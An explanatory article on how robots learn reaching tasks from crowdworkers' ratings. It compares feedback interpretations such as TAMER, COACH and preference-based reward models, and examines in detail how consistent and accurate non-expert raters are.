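# Non-expert human feedback in robot reaching tasks: how reliable crowdworkers' ratings are and how they change what the robot learns

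## How does a robot learn to reach from a person's ratings?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. When the program controls a robot, an engineer usually writes the formula that produces those numbers. People can instead supply the numbers by watching the robot and rating what it does. The raters don't need to know robotics or machine learning, and researchers often hire crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through an online platform.

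Reaching is a common test of this idea. The robot must bring its gripper or hand to a target, often to press, touch or grasp it. Almost anyone can see whether an arm is moving towards a button, so this is about the easiest judgement to ask of a non-expert. Even so, people rate the same movement differently on different occasions and disagree with one another about what a good movement is. How much this harms learning depends partly on the algorithm, because algorithms interpret ratings differently.

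### A gripper, a button and a reward

In a simple reaching task, a gripper hangs over a grid of squares, one of which holds a button. The gripper can move one square left, right, forward or backward, or it can press down. Each of these five moves is an *action*. The robot chooses an action based on the *state*, which here is the gripper's square and the button's square. After each action the robot receives a *reward*: +0.5 for a step towards the button, −0.5 for a step away, −1 for pressing an empty square, and +10 for pressing the button, which ends the attempt. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) defines similar values for a real robot arm with the same five moves.

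Suppose the gripper starts two squares to the left of the button. Moving right twice and pressing gives a total reward, or *return*, of 0.5 + 0.5 + 10 = 11. A gripper that first moves one square left and then comes back also collects 11, because the −0.5 for stepping away and the +0.5 for stepping back cancel out. To favor shorter routes, most algorithms discount rewards, so that each counts for a fixed fraction of what it would have counted one move earlier. With a fraction of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 9.05 and the detour 7.28.

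A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be a table ("in this square, go right") or a set of probabilities for the five moves. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses the standard definition of the *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), which is the discounted return the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If the gripper is one square to the left of the button and its policy is the best possible, moving right has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and moving left has 7.645. Moving left still has a high Q-value because the gripper can turn round and press the button a little later.

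The *advantage* strips that out. It compares an action with the robot's own habits:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected discounted return from the state when the robot follows its policy. For the gripper with the best policy, V is 9.5, so moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving left has an advantage of about −1.86. A bad gripper that is stuck in this square, pressing the empty surface forever, has a V of −10, the discounted sum of endless −1s. For this gripper, moving left has an advantage of +1.85 because it interrupts the pressing. Whether moving left from this square is a mistake or an improvement therefore depends on the robot's policy, and a person watching might well rate it accordingly.

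### Why ask people

The reward on the grid took one sentence to write, but it did not penalise wandering until the discount was added. Rewards are harder to write for real tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that, for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself.

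A person could instead demonstrate the task by steering the robot through it, but this works poorly when the arm has many joints or when controlling it takes skill. Judging the robot's attempts takes less skill, because someone who can't steer a seven-jointed arm to a button can still tell whether it got there.

Ratings come in three main forms. *Binary feedback* labels a behaviour good or bad, but doesn't show how good or bad it is. *Scalar feedback* is a number on a scale, such as 0 to 10, which does show degree, but only if the rater uses the scale consistently. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored a simulated robot's whole attempts at pressing a button, and about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. It requires no scale,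 but doesn't show whether either behaviour was good.

### What a single "good" can mean

When the gripper is one square left of the button and moves right, the rater clicks "good" and the computer records +1. An obvious approach is to treat that +1 like any other reward and use reinforcement learning to maximise the total.

A robot that treats ratings as rewards can learn the wrong behaviour even when the rater makes no mistakes. Suppose the rater clicks "good" for every step towards the button and for the press, and stays silent otherwise. If each move's reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9, going straight to the button from two squares away earns three clicks worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping towards the button and back again forever earns a click on every other move, which is worth 5.26, so the policy with the higher return never presses the button. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues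 (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and report that they often occurred in earlier experiments with human feedback.

The early methods were attempts to get around this problem by interpreting the rater's click differently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, groups them by interpretation.

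**TAMER** came first, in 2009. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built it on the idea that a person who rates a move has already thought about where the move leads. There is then no need to add up ratings over time. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the rating a person would give, and the robot takes whichever action has the highest prediction. When a rating h arrives, the program computes the error of its prediction and corrects the weights w of the function:

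error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

w ← w + α × error × f(s, a)

Here f(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and α is a step size. With one weight for each move and α = 0.5, the first "good" raises the prediction for "right" from 0 to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.75, and with more "good" ratings it levels off at 1. The robot gains nothing by moving back and forth, because it considers only the next rating.

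People react late, so the program also has to work out which action a click was about. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, who replaced the simple function with a neural network, wrote the objective as a weighted squared error:

loss = c × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

The factor c is the estimated chance that the person's click referred to a given state and action. Only states and actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the click received any weight.

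When a robot learns to predict a person's ratings, a rating below the current prediction lowers that prediction, even if the rating is praise. MacGlashan and colleagues observed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still whenever a ball was in view by rewarding it with many rapid clicks, which the program added into one large rating. When they later gave it a single click for staying, it drove forward, because one click was so far below the predicted total that "stay" fell below "forward" in the ranking.

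Their alternative was **COACH**, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats a rating as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action was than what this robot usually does. The evidence for this interpretation comes from an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares, and they rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. They did not know that the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog walked straight through the forbidden squares (bad), took a detour (tolerable) or took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

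The dog's first step in that last round was the same for everyone. People whose dog had been bad rated the step 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had already been taking the detour gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. So the sign of the rating depended on the dog's past behaviour, which neither TAMER nor ordinary reinforcement learning allows for. The ratings only partly match the advantage, though, because a dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, and participants in the detour group punished it. Perhaps they were judging partly by improvement and partly against the shortest route required by the instructions.

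COACH changes the policy directly, with no prediction in between:

θ ← θ + α × h × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. If a gripper moves left or right with equal probability and α is 1 in the simplest such policy, one "good" for moving right raises its probability from 50% to 73%, while one "bad" instead lowers it to 27%. Praise always makes the action more likely, so this rule cannot explain the TurtleBot's unlearning. In a later version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), h could only be −1, 0 or 1, so the rating determined the direction of the change but not its size.

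The policy is mathematically guaranteed to settle at a local optimum if the ratings equal the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant of COACH under the same condition. This condition is strong because human raters can't compute an advantage and can only guess at the robot's habits by watching it. On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that the trainer had to assemble from simpler parts. A co-author did the training using animal-training techniques, so the result applies to a skilled trainer.

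The third reading, *policy shaping*, is the most literal. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats "good" as a claim that the action was the right one, with some chance that the claim is wrong.

If the gripper stuck pressing an empty square finally steps left, away from the button, a relieved rater might click "good". TAMER would then predict that people approve of moving left from this square, until later ratings correct it. COACH would make the move more likely, which is useful at first, but the rater should reverse the rating once the gripper has stopped pressing at random. Policy shaping would treat the click as evidence that left is the best move, which is false. Whether the rater made an error therefore depends on which algorithm uses the rating. Researchers have not agreed on one interpretation. A recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping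 in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), still distinguishes between signals that add to a reward, signals that replace it, and guidance that works alongside it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons need a translation step, because "this clip is better than that one" is not a number the robot can maximise. The standard translation is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the ratings of chess players. A *reward model* r̂ assigns a number to each state and action. Add up those numbers over each clip to get R₁ and R₂. The model then says how likely a person is to prefer the first clip:

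P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the gripper steps right and presses the button in clip 1, and the current reward model scores those moves 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of R₁ = 1.5. In clip 2, the gripper steps left and presses an empty square, and the model scores those moves −0.2 and −0.3, for a total of R₂ = −0.5. The predicted chance that a rater picks clip 1 is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−0.5) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61), or about 88%.

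Training adjusts r̂ to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks clip 1, the penalty is 0.13 and r̂ changes little. If the rater picks clip 2, the penalty is 2.13, and the program moves the two sums closer together. The formula uses only the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding 5 to the reward of every move in both clips would leave the 88% unchanged. The program can therefore learn from comparisons which behaviour is better, but not whether it is good enough.

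Christiano and colleagues made this work at scale in 2017. Their system ran three processes at the same time: the robot practised against the current reward model, the program sent people pairs of clips from that practice, and the reward model was refitted to all the answers so far. The reward is added up over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the problem of the shuttling gripper could return. New comparisons guard against this because, when a policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, its clips go to raters, who can mark them down. The team found that collecting answers during training prevented such exploitation.

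The team also allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If a rater hits the wrong key on an obvious pair, with a gap of 10 between the sums, this assumption cuts the resulting penalty from 10 under the plain formula to about 3.

The raters were contractors who read one or two sentences about each task and then chose between clips of one to two seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer. They gave 700 answers per task for a set of simulated robot tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry formula as the common link between preferences and rewards, even when the robot learns only from recorded data.

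### Who does the rating

Early studies recruited whoever was available. Knox and Stone had nine people train a program to play Tetris and nineteen train a simulated car to climb a hill. At least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. The self-taught programs used for comparison improved far more slowly, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In the car task, the four trainers with no background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. The sample was small, but the result was an early sign that expertise might matter little for simple judgements.

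The evidence from physical robots was thinner. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) taught a wheeled humanoid called Nexi to turn towards an object, drive up to it and stop just short, which is close to a reaching task. Knox himself trained the robot, using two buttons worth +1 and −1, in 27 minutes of active training. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the robot and the trainer had different information about what was happening. For example, an action had begun before it was visible, or the sensors had lost track of the object. Such mismatches can make even an expert's ratings misleading, because the ratings may be applied to the wrong action.

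Crowdworkers offered a way to get many more raters quickly. According to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), a requester on Mechanical Turk posts a task with a base payment, and any qualified worker can accept it. The requester then approves or rejects the work and may add a bonus. Workers whose work is rejected aren't paid, and their approval rating, which serves as their reputation, drops. For robotics research, workers can rate recorded clips without visiting a laboratory, and people without training in robotics resemble the eventual users of a household robot more closely than graduate students do. However, approval is harder to judge for ratings than for tasks like transcription, because a requester has no recording or other source to check an opinion against.

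As of 2026, robots commonly learn a working policy first, in simulation or from synthetic feedback, and then fine-tune it using people's comparisons and ratings. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across 20 studies of people working with robots. Ten of those studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

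## How consistent are crowdworkers when they rate a simple reach?

In 2023, Yu and colleagues at Tufts University tested this directly by showing crowdworkers the same movement of a real robot arm twice and comparing their ratings. They hid the repetition from the workers. The arm only had to press a button, a task chosen to be easy so that confusion about the goal would not explain changes in the ratings. Even so, workers who could answer only "good" or "bad" contradicted themselves on almost one clip in four.

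### A hundred clips, shown twice

The robot was a humanoid with a seven-jointed Kinova Jaco arm, a gripper, and a head camera that located a green button. It could make the same five moves as the gripper on the grid. Each move covered about 4 to 5 centimetres, varying because the arm was imprecise. The program distinguished 700 states, which is few for a robot but comparable to other experiments in which people train real robots.

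To get a mixture of good and bad moves, the team took the robot's behaviour from a partly trained policy. They recorded three successful and three failed attempts and divided them into 100 three-second clips, each showing a single move. Workers saw the clips in order, so they could follow each attempt, and then saw the whole set again in the same order. The team didn't tell them that the second hundred repeated the first. In a pilot, the team had asked three robotics experts whether they noticed the repetition, and none had. Three is a small sample, though, and any worker who did recognise the clips could have repeated old answers from memory, which would make the ratings look more consistent than they were.

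The team recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk. To keep out bots, they required at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They did not require the site's "Masters" qualification for top workers or any relevant background, because they wanted to see what ordinary non-experts would do. Half the workers rated each move good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone received the same pay. The scale had no negative numbers, partly because everyday rating scales rarely have them and partly because a zero in the middle would have encouraged workers to sort the moves into good and bad.

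Before starting, workers read a short instruction and watched a video of a person pressing the button. The video showed a person so that it would not suggest how the robot should move. The next clip appeared after each rating. The job took an average of 29 minutes and 22 seconds with binary feedback and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores, although the clips lasted only ten minutes in total. Workers therefore saw each clip a second time roughly 15 minutes after the first. Yu and colleagues describe no attention checks, so their averages may include ratings from people who clicked without watching.

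### How often did workers repeat their own ratings?

*Self-agreement* is the share of clips that a worker rates the same way both times. With binary feedback, it averaged 76.3% across the 45 workers. With scores, workers repeated their first score exactly 25.2% of the time, came within one point of it 58.2% of the time, and came within two points 77.7% of the time.

If the two scores must match exactly or within one point, binary feedback is significantly more consistent than scores. With a tolerance of two points, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that scores are about as stable as binary labels once small mismatches are allowed. But a wider tolerance also produces more matches by chance, so the percentages mean little without knowing how often random clicks would match.

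The study does not give agreement rates for random clicking, but they can be calculated. A worker who picks "good" or "bad" at random, equally often, matches their own earlier label 50% of the time. A worker who picks evenly at random from the eleven scores can produce 121 equally likely pairs of first and second scores. The two scores are equal in 11 of those pairs (9%), within one point in 31 (26%), and within two points in 49 (40%).

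Few people use every answer equally often, though, and favouring some answers raises the numbers. The last column of the table assumes that a binary rater answers at random but clicks "good" nine times in ten, and that a score rater picks at random from five neighbouring scores, such as 3 to 7.

| What counts as the same rating | Workers' average | Random clicks, all answers used evenly | Random clicks, narrower habits |
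|---|---|---|---|
| Same binary label | 76.3% | 50% | 82% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% | 20% |
| Within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 52% |
| Within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 76% |

The workers agreed much more often than they would have by chance if they had used every rating on the scale equally often. One way to compare the rows is by how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the workers closed. They closed 53% of it with binary labels, 18% with exact scores, 44% with scores within one point and 63% with scores within two. On that measure, scores with a two-point tolerance did slightly better than binary labels.

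Someone scoring at random within the narrower range of 3 to 7 would come within two points of their earlier score 76% of the time, almost as often as the real workers did. This doesn't show that the workers scored at random. Most of them gave a balance of high and low ratings, but so would someone who used only scores from 3 to 7, and telling whether they used a wider range would require each worker's own spread of scores. The match between 76.3% and 77.7% is therefore weak evidence that scores are as stable as binary labels.

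A two-point tolerance can also hide a change from "bad" to "good". If a move gets a 4 and later a 6, the scores count as agreement, even though a program that splits the scale at 5 would label them differently.

### How many of the labels were wrong?

Self-agreement measures how consistently workers rate the same clip, but a robot's designer would rather know how often their ratings are wrong. For binary labels, we can calculate a lower limit on the error rate if we assume that every clip has a right label, which is the same on both viewings. It is reasonable to assume the right label stayed the same here because workers saw identical recordings. If a worker calls a clip good once and bad once, exactly one of those labels is wrong. Workers did this on 23.7% of clips, so at least half that share, or about 12% of all their labels, must have been wrong.

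This lower limit leaves out the clips that a worker got wrong both times. Estimating those takes two stronger assumptions. One is that errors are symmetric, so that a worker is as likely to call a good move bad as to call a bad move good. The other is that errors are independent, so that a mistake on the first viewing doesn't make a mistake on the second more likely. If each label is wrong with probability e, two labels for the same clip match when both are right or both are wrong:

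(1 − e)² + e² = 0.763

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.763 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.137

So about 14% of the binary labels would be wrong. Yu and colleagues did not make this estimate, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

Workers probably differ in how careful they are, but the formula treats them as if they were all alike. If half of them never made a mistake, the other half would have to be wrong 39% of the time to produce the same average self-agreement, and the overall error rate would be 19%.

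A more serious problem is that a consistently mistaken worker looks reliable. For example, a worker might believe that the arm should line up with the button sideways before it moves forward, and so mark early forward moves as bad on both viewings, even though they bring the gripper closer. If beliefs like this reversed the correct label on a tenth of the clips, and workers still made random errors 14% of the time, self-agreement would still be 76.3%, but 21% of the labels would be wrong. At the extreme, a worker who clicks "good" 200 times has perfect self-agreement, but those ratings give the robot no information about which moves are better.

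Some evidence from another task suggests that human labels can depart from a reward for reasons other than carelessness. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* checked people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand's behaviour against the reward that defines the task. The comparisons contradicted the reward 55% of the time in one dataset and 60% in the other. Random clicking would contradict it about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that people were applying some other standard, or that the reward left out something they cared about. They may have applied that standard very consistently, in which case measuring how often they agreed with themselves wouldn't have revealed the mismatch.

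The estimate can also be wrong because some moves are hard to classify. If workers were certain about 53% of the clips and guessed at random on the other 47%, their self-agreement would again be about 76%. Half of the guesses would count as errors, giving an error rate of nearly 24%, though a borderline move arguably has no right label. The 14% is best treated as a working estimate of random error in a task like this one. The true share of wrong labels could be much higher, and self-agreement alone can't set an upper limit on it.

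### Ratings drifted during the half hour

If workers changed their ratings only through random slips, increases and decreases would roughly cancel out. Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing each worker's average rating in the first hundred clips with their average in the second hundred. They counted a shift when the average moved by more than 0.5 points for scores or 0.05 for binary ratings. By this measure, 74 of the 90 workers shifted. Ratings rose for 48 of them (23 using binary labels and 25 using scores) and fell for the other 26.

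A typical binary rater changed about 24 labels out of 100. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about a dozen of the 45 binary raters would end up with a difference of more than five labels by chance, but 33 did. Many workers must have become more lenient or more severe as they went on, and more became lenient than severe. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple. Every worker saw the clips in the same order, so the study can't separate that explanation from practice, boredom or anything else that changes over half an hour.

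This also affects the 14% estimate. A rater who becomes less strict between the two viewings may apply both the old and the new standard without error, but the formula counts all of the resulting contradictions as random errors.

The team also used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether each worker's shift was statistically significant. This involves ranking the worker's ratings from both sessions together to see whether those from one session tend to be higher. After correcting for the number of tests, the team found significant shifts in 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 score raters.

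The test is *unpaired*, meaning it ignores which ratings belong to the same clip. If a worker changed 30 labels from good to bad and 30 from bad to good, their self-agreement would be 40%, yet the test would find no change because the number of "good" labels would be the same. The test is also rather insensitive to real shifts in level. With binary labels, a worker who approves of about half the clips would have to change that share by more than 20 percentage points to be counted. A paired test, which compares the two ratings of each clip, would have detected smaller shifts. So more than 15 binary raters probably drifted, and the 15 who were counted drifted by a large amount.

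The larger count for scores is harder to interpret. Scores may really drift more, but the test can also detect small changes on an eleven-point scale that would not show up in a choice between two labels.

### Do workers disagree about the robot or about the scale?

Yu and colleagues used the same test to compare each worker with the 44 others in their group. On average, a binary rater's feedback differed significantly from that of 25.58 others (58.1%), and a score rater's from that of 37.13 others (84.4%).

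These figures mainly show that workers rate at different levels, rather than how often they disagree about the robot. Suppose Ana scores three moves 2, 4 and 6, and Ben scores the same moves 5, 7 and 9. They rank the moves in the same order, but across a hundred clips scored this way, the test would find a large difference between them. If Carla scores the moves 6, 4 and 2, she reverses Ana's ranking, but the test would find no difference because they used the same set of numbers. A robot that learned only from the order of the scores would learn the same thing from Ana and Ben, and the opposite from Carla.

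The 84.4% could therefore overstate or understate how much workers disagreed about the movements. The team's plots of all the ratings show both agreement and large differences between workers. Correlating each pair of workers' ratings would show how much of the difference was about the robot, but the team correlated ratings only with the quantities that learning algorithms estimate.

Later studies of robot videos did measure whether people ranked behaviours in the same order, and found close agreement. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight annotators rated 800 videos of a simulated arm from 1 to 5, and the correlation for a single rater was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot attempts from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking had an average correlation of 0.91 with the consensus of the others.

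These raters could agree more easily than the crowdworkers because they judged whole attempts, some of which plainly failed, and *Eval-Actions* told its experts the outcome. A three-second clip of an arm moving five centimetres to the left usually has no outcome to judge. The comparison suggests that people can agree well about robot behaviour, but it doesn't show that crowdworkers agreed about single moves.

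Training also brings raters closer together. The annotators in *RoboJudge* (2026) scored robot videos from 1 to 5 on how physically plausible they were and how well they followed an instruction. In the first of four practice rounds, two annotators gave the same score only 32.8% of the time, not far above the 20% expected if they had picked scores at random. After each round, reviewers compared the scores with written definitions and gave feedback. By the last round, exact agreement had risen to 52.9%, and agreement within one point had risen from 76.2% to 92.1%. This suggests that at least some of the early disagreement was about how to apply the scale. The same may be true of some of the disagreement among the workers at Tufts, who had one short instruction and no practice.

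### What do other repeated ratings show?

Yu and colleagues repeated each clip only once, because further repeats might have alerted the workers. They note that this limits what the study can show about changes in feedback. If a worker calls a move good and then bad, the researchers cannot tell whether the worker made a mistake or changed their mind. A third viewing would help, because a worker who had made a mistake would probably go back to "good" rather than stay with "bad".

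In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study outside robotics, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same questions many more times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they gave an answer different from their usual one about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The 14% estimate for binary robot ratings falls within that range, but the kidney study excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and the judgements were very different.

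Over Keswani and colleagues' repeated sessions, some people seemed to simplify how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without any clear direction. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. If ratings of robots behave the same way, 76.3% may be too high for a robot that someone trains over several days, because the crowdworkers' two viewings were only minutes apart.

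Few recent studies show people the same robot clip twice, and those that do tend to use the repeats to screen raters. The closest is *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched videos of wheeled robots moving around people and rated them on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Everyone was asked to rate the same 15 control videos, five of which appeared twice.

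The team measured each person's consistency with weighted kappa, which counts large discrepancies more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 34 people who rated all the control videos, 8 scored below 0.1, so their first and second ratings agreed little or no better than chance. The team discarded their ratings and those of six people who differed too much from the group. Twenty-two raters remained, so two people apparently failed both checks.

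Five repeated videos are very few for judging a rater's consistency, and as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues acknowledge, a small change in someone's answers can greatly affect the result. Some of the eight may have scored badly by chance. But if nearly a quarter of raters are close to random and the rest are fairly steady, an average error rate describes neither group well, and the same may be true of the 14%.

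*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used repeated questions to weight its raters. Ten people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and chose which of five possible actions they would want a robot to take, with more than one choice allowed. They answered 20 scenes twice, and each person's weight in the final results was the share of their decisions that stayed the same. Chance agreement is also a problem here, because participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who selected actions at random at that rate would leave about 51% of their decisions unchanged, and would therefore count about half as much as a perfectly consistent person.

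People are much more consistent when asked what happened than when asked how good it was. For *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator marked key moments in recordings of robots and then, at least 24 hours later, marked 16 of the recordings again without seeing the earlier marks. The annotator picked the same video frame for 22 of the 24 key moments identified both times. One careful annotator can't represent a crowd, but the result suggests that seeing what a robot did is not the main difficulty.

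People seem to be less consistent when the options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, which would correspond to an error rate of 20% under the formula used above. Preferences that people had first described as slight were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. In the kidney choices, people also changed their answers more often when the advantages were divided between the two patients. A robot arm moving straight away from the button is presumably easy to rate, while a diagonal approach made of small sideways steps is harder. Yu and colleagues report self-agreement for each worker but not for each kind of move, so their 76.3% could combine near-perfect consistency on obvious mistakes with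 consistency little better than chance on the rest.

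## Why do people rate the same movement differently?

Suppose the button is two squares ahead of the gripper, with a mug on the square between them and a box just to the left of the mug. Counting the press, going around on the right takes five moves and going around on the left takes seven, but the gripper steps left.

If a robot arm takes the left-hand route to a button when the right-hand route is shorter, one rater might think the movement is good enough but press "bad" by accident. Another might press "bad" on purpose because the route is longer, while a less strict rater presses "good" because it still leads to the button. People can also differ over what the rating is for. A rater who has just watched the gripper knock over a mug might press "good" to encourage it for avoiding the mug this time, even though she knows the other route is shorter. Someone who only rates serious mistakes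 might not press anything.

The remedy depends on why raters disagree, which the robot can't tell from the labels alone. More labels would average out accidental errors, but they would not resolve disagreement about whether two extra moves matter, or help a program that treats encouragement as a judgement about the route.

### How common are slips?

Slips are easiest to measure when the right answer is obvious. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats. A rat appeared at an edge of the screen every two seconds, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges, so anyone could see whether it chose correctly. Even so, about 8.5% of volunteers' labels were wrong, as were 3.4% of those from one group of Mechanical Turk workers. One participant described "hitting the wrong buttons", and another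 had trouble with the timing.

Both rates are below the 14% estimated for the crowdworkers at Tufts, who set their own pace. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that much of the crowdworkers' inconsistency came from doubt about the moves or changing standards, and less from accidental clicks.

### Five ways to differ from a simulated rater

Researchers often test a learning algorithm with a *simulated rater*, a program that produces labels from a known reward or policy. Papers often call it an oracle. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback and found that 13 used simulated raters. Most of these programs responded instantly and never made a mistake. To describe how people depart from this ideal, the team defined five dimensions:

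- *Frequency* is the share of the robot's actions that get a label.
- *Delay* is the average time from the start of an action to the rating.
- *Strictness* is how good an action must be before the rater approves of it.
- *Bias* is how much the rater leans towards approval or disapproval.
- *Accuracy* is how often the rater gives the label that a perfect simulated rater would give.

The last three need a trained policy for comparison. An action is *optimal* if it is the one the trained policy would choose. Each action also has a rank r, from 1 for the best available action to 0 for the worst. With five possible moves, the ranks are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The formulas are:

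accuracy = actions with the correct label / all actions

bias = ½ + ½ × (share of actions approved − share of actions that were optimal)

strictness = ½ × (mean r of approved actions + mean of 1 − r for disapproved actions)

A label is correct if it approves an optimal action or rejects a non-optimal one, and giving no feedback counts as incorrect. A bias of 0.5 is neutral, and anything higher is positive.

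Suppose the robot makes ten moves, of which six are the best available, two are second-best and two are the worst. Four raters would get these values:

| Rater | Accuracy | Bias | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only the best moves and rejects the rest | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Approves the second-best moves too | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Approves the best moves and is otherwise silent | 0.60 | 0.50 | undefined |
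| Clicks at random (on average) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Under this formula, the more lenient rater comes out as stricter. The formula can be rewritten as ½ + ½ × (mean rank of approved actions − mean rank of disapproved actions), so it measures how well the labels separate good moves from bad ones rather than how good a move must be for the rater to approve it.

Huang and colleagues then tested real people. They recruited 24 participants on a university campus and excluded two who had not followed the instructions. Nearly all had little or no experience with robots. A robot arm held a plastic cup and tried to lower it over a small robot that stayed in place. The arm could move in four directions or lower the cup, much like the gripper on the grid. After ten minutes of practice, participants spent 20 minutes rating ten attempts with two buttons, one for good and one for bad. They then watched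 a simulated rater label the arm's moves and adjusted five sliders until the simulated rater behaved the way they thought they had.

About half the participants did not rate every action. Ninety percent had a slight positive bias, and most had strictness values between 50% and 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that people were more lenient than a perfect simulated rater, perhaps because they recognise several ways to do a task or want to be kind to the robot.

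The strictness values are weak evidence for this, since random clicking would also give 50%. The positive bias is better evidence, but if fewer than half of the arm's moves were optimal, slips alone would push the bias slightly above neutral, because there would be more bad moves to approve by mistake than good ones to reject. Some apparent errors may also arise because ratings are compared with the trained policy. When the small robot is diagonally ahead, the arm can move forward and then left, or left and then forward. If the trained policy uses one order, a person who approves of the other counts as inaccurate.

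People knew little about their own rating habits. Seven believed that they reacted within a hundredth of a second, and eight that they were at least 99% accurate. The team correlated the slider settings with the measured values for every dimension except frequency, whose slider did not go low enough for some participants. Only the correlation for bias was significant, at 0.634. The others were 0.332 for accuracy, −0.154 for delay and −0.011 for strictness. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so a moderate link for accuracy remains possible. The low figure for strictness may be due more to the formula than to poor self-knowledge, because the slider set a minimum rank for approval and the formula measured something else. A designer could reasonably ask raters whether they lean towards praise, but should not rely on their estimates of their own accuracy.

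### What does silence mean?

The rater in the third row of the table gives the robot complete information, provided the robot treats her silence as "bad". Loftin and colleagues studied this in their dog-training task, where people could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. They sorted training sessions by how people usually responded to correct and incorrect actions. The Mechanical Turk column below combines three studies in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

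| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
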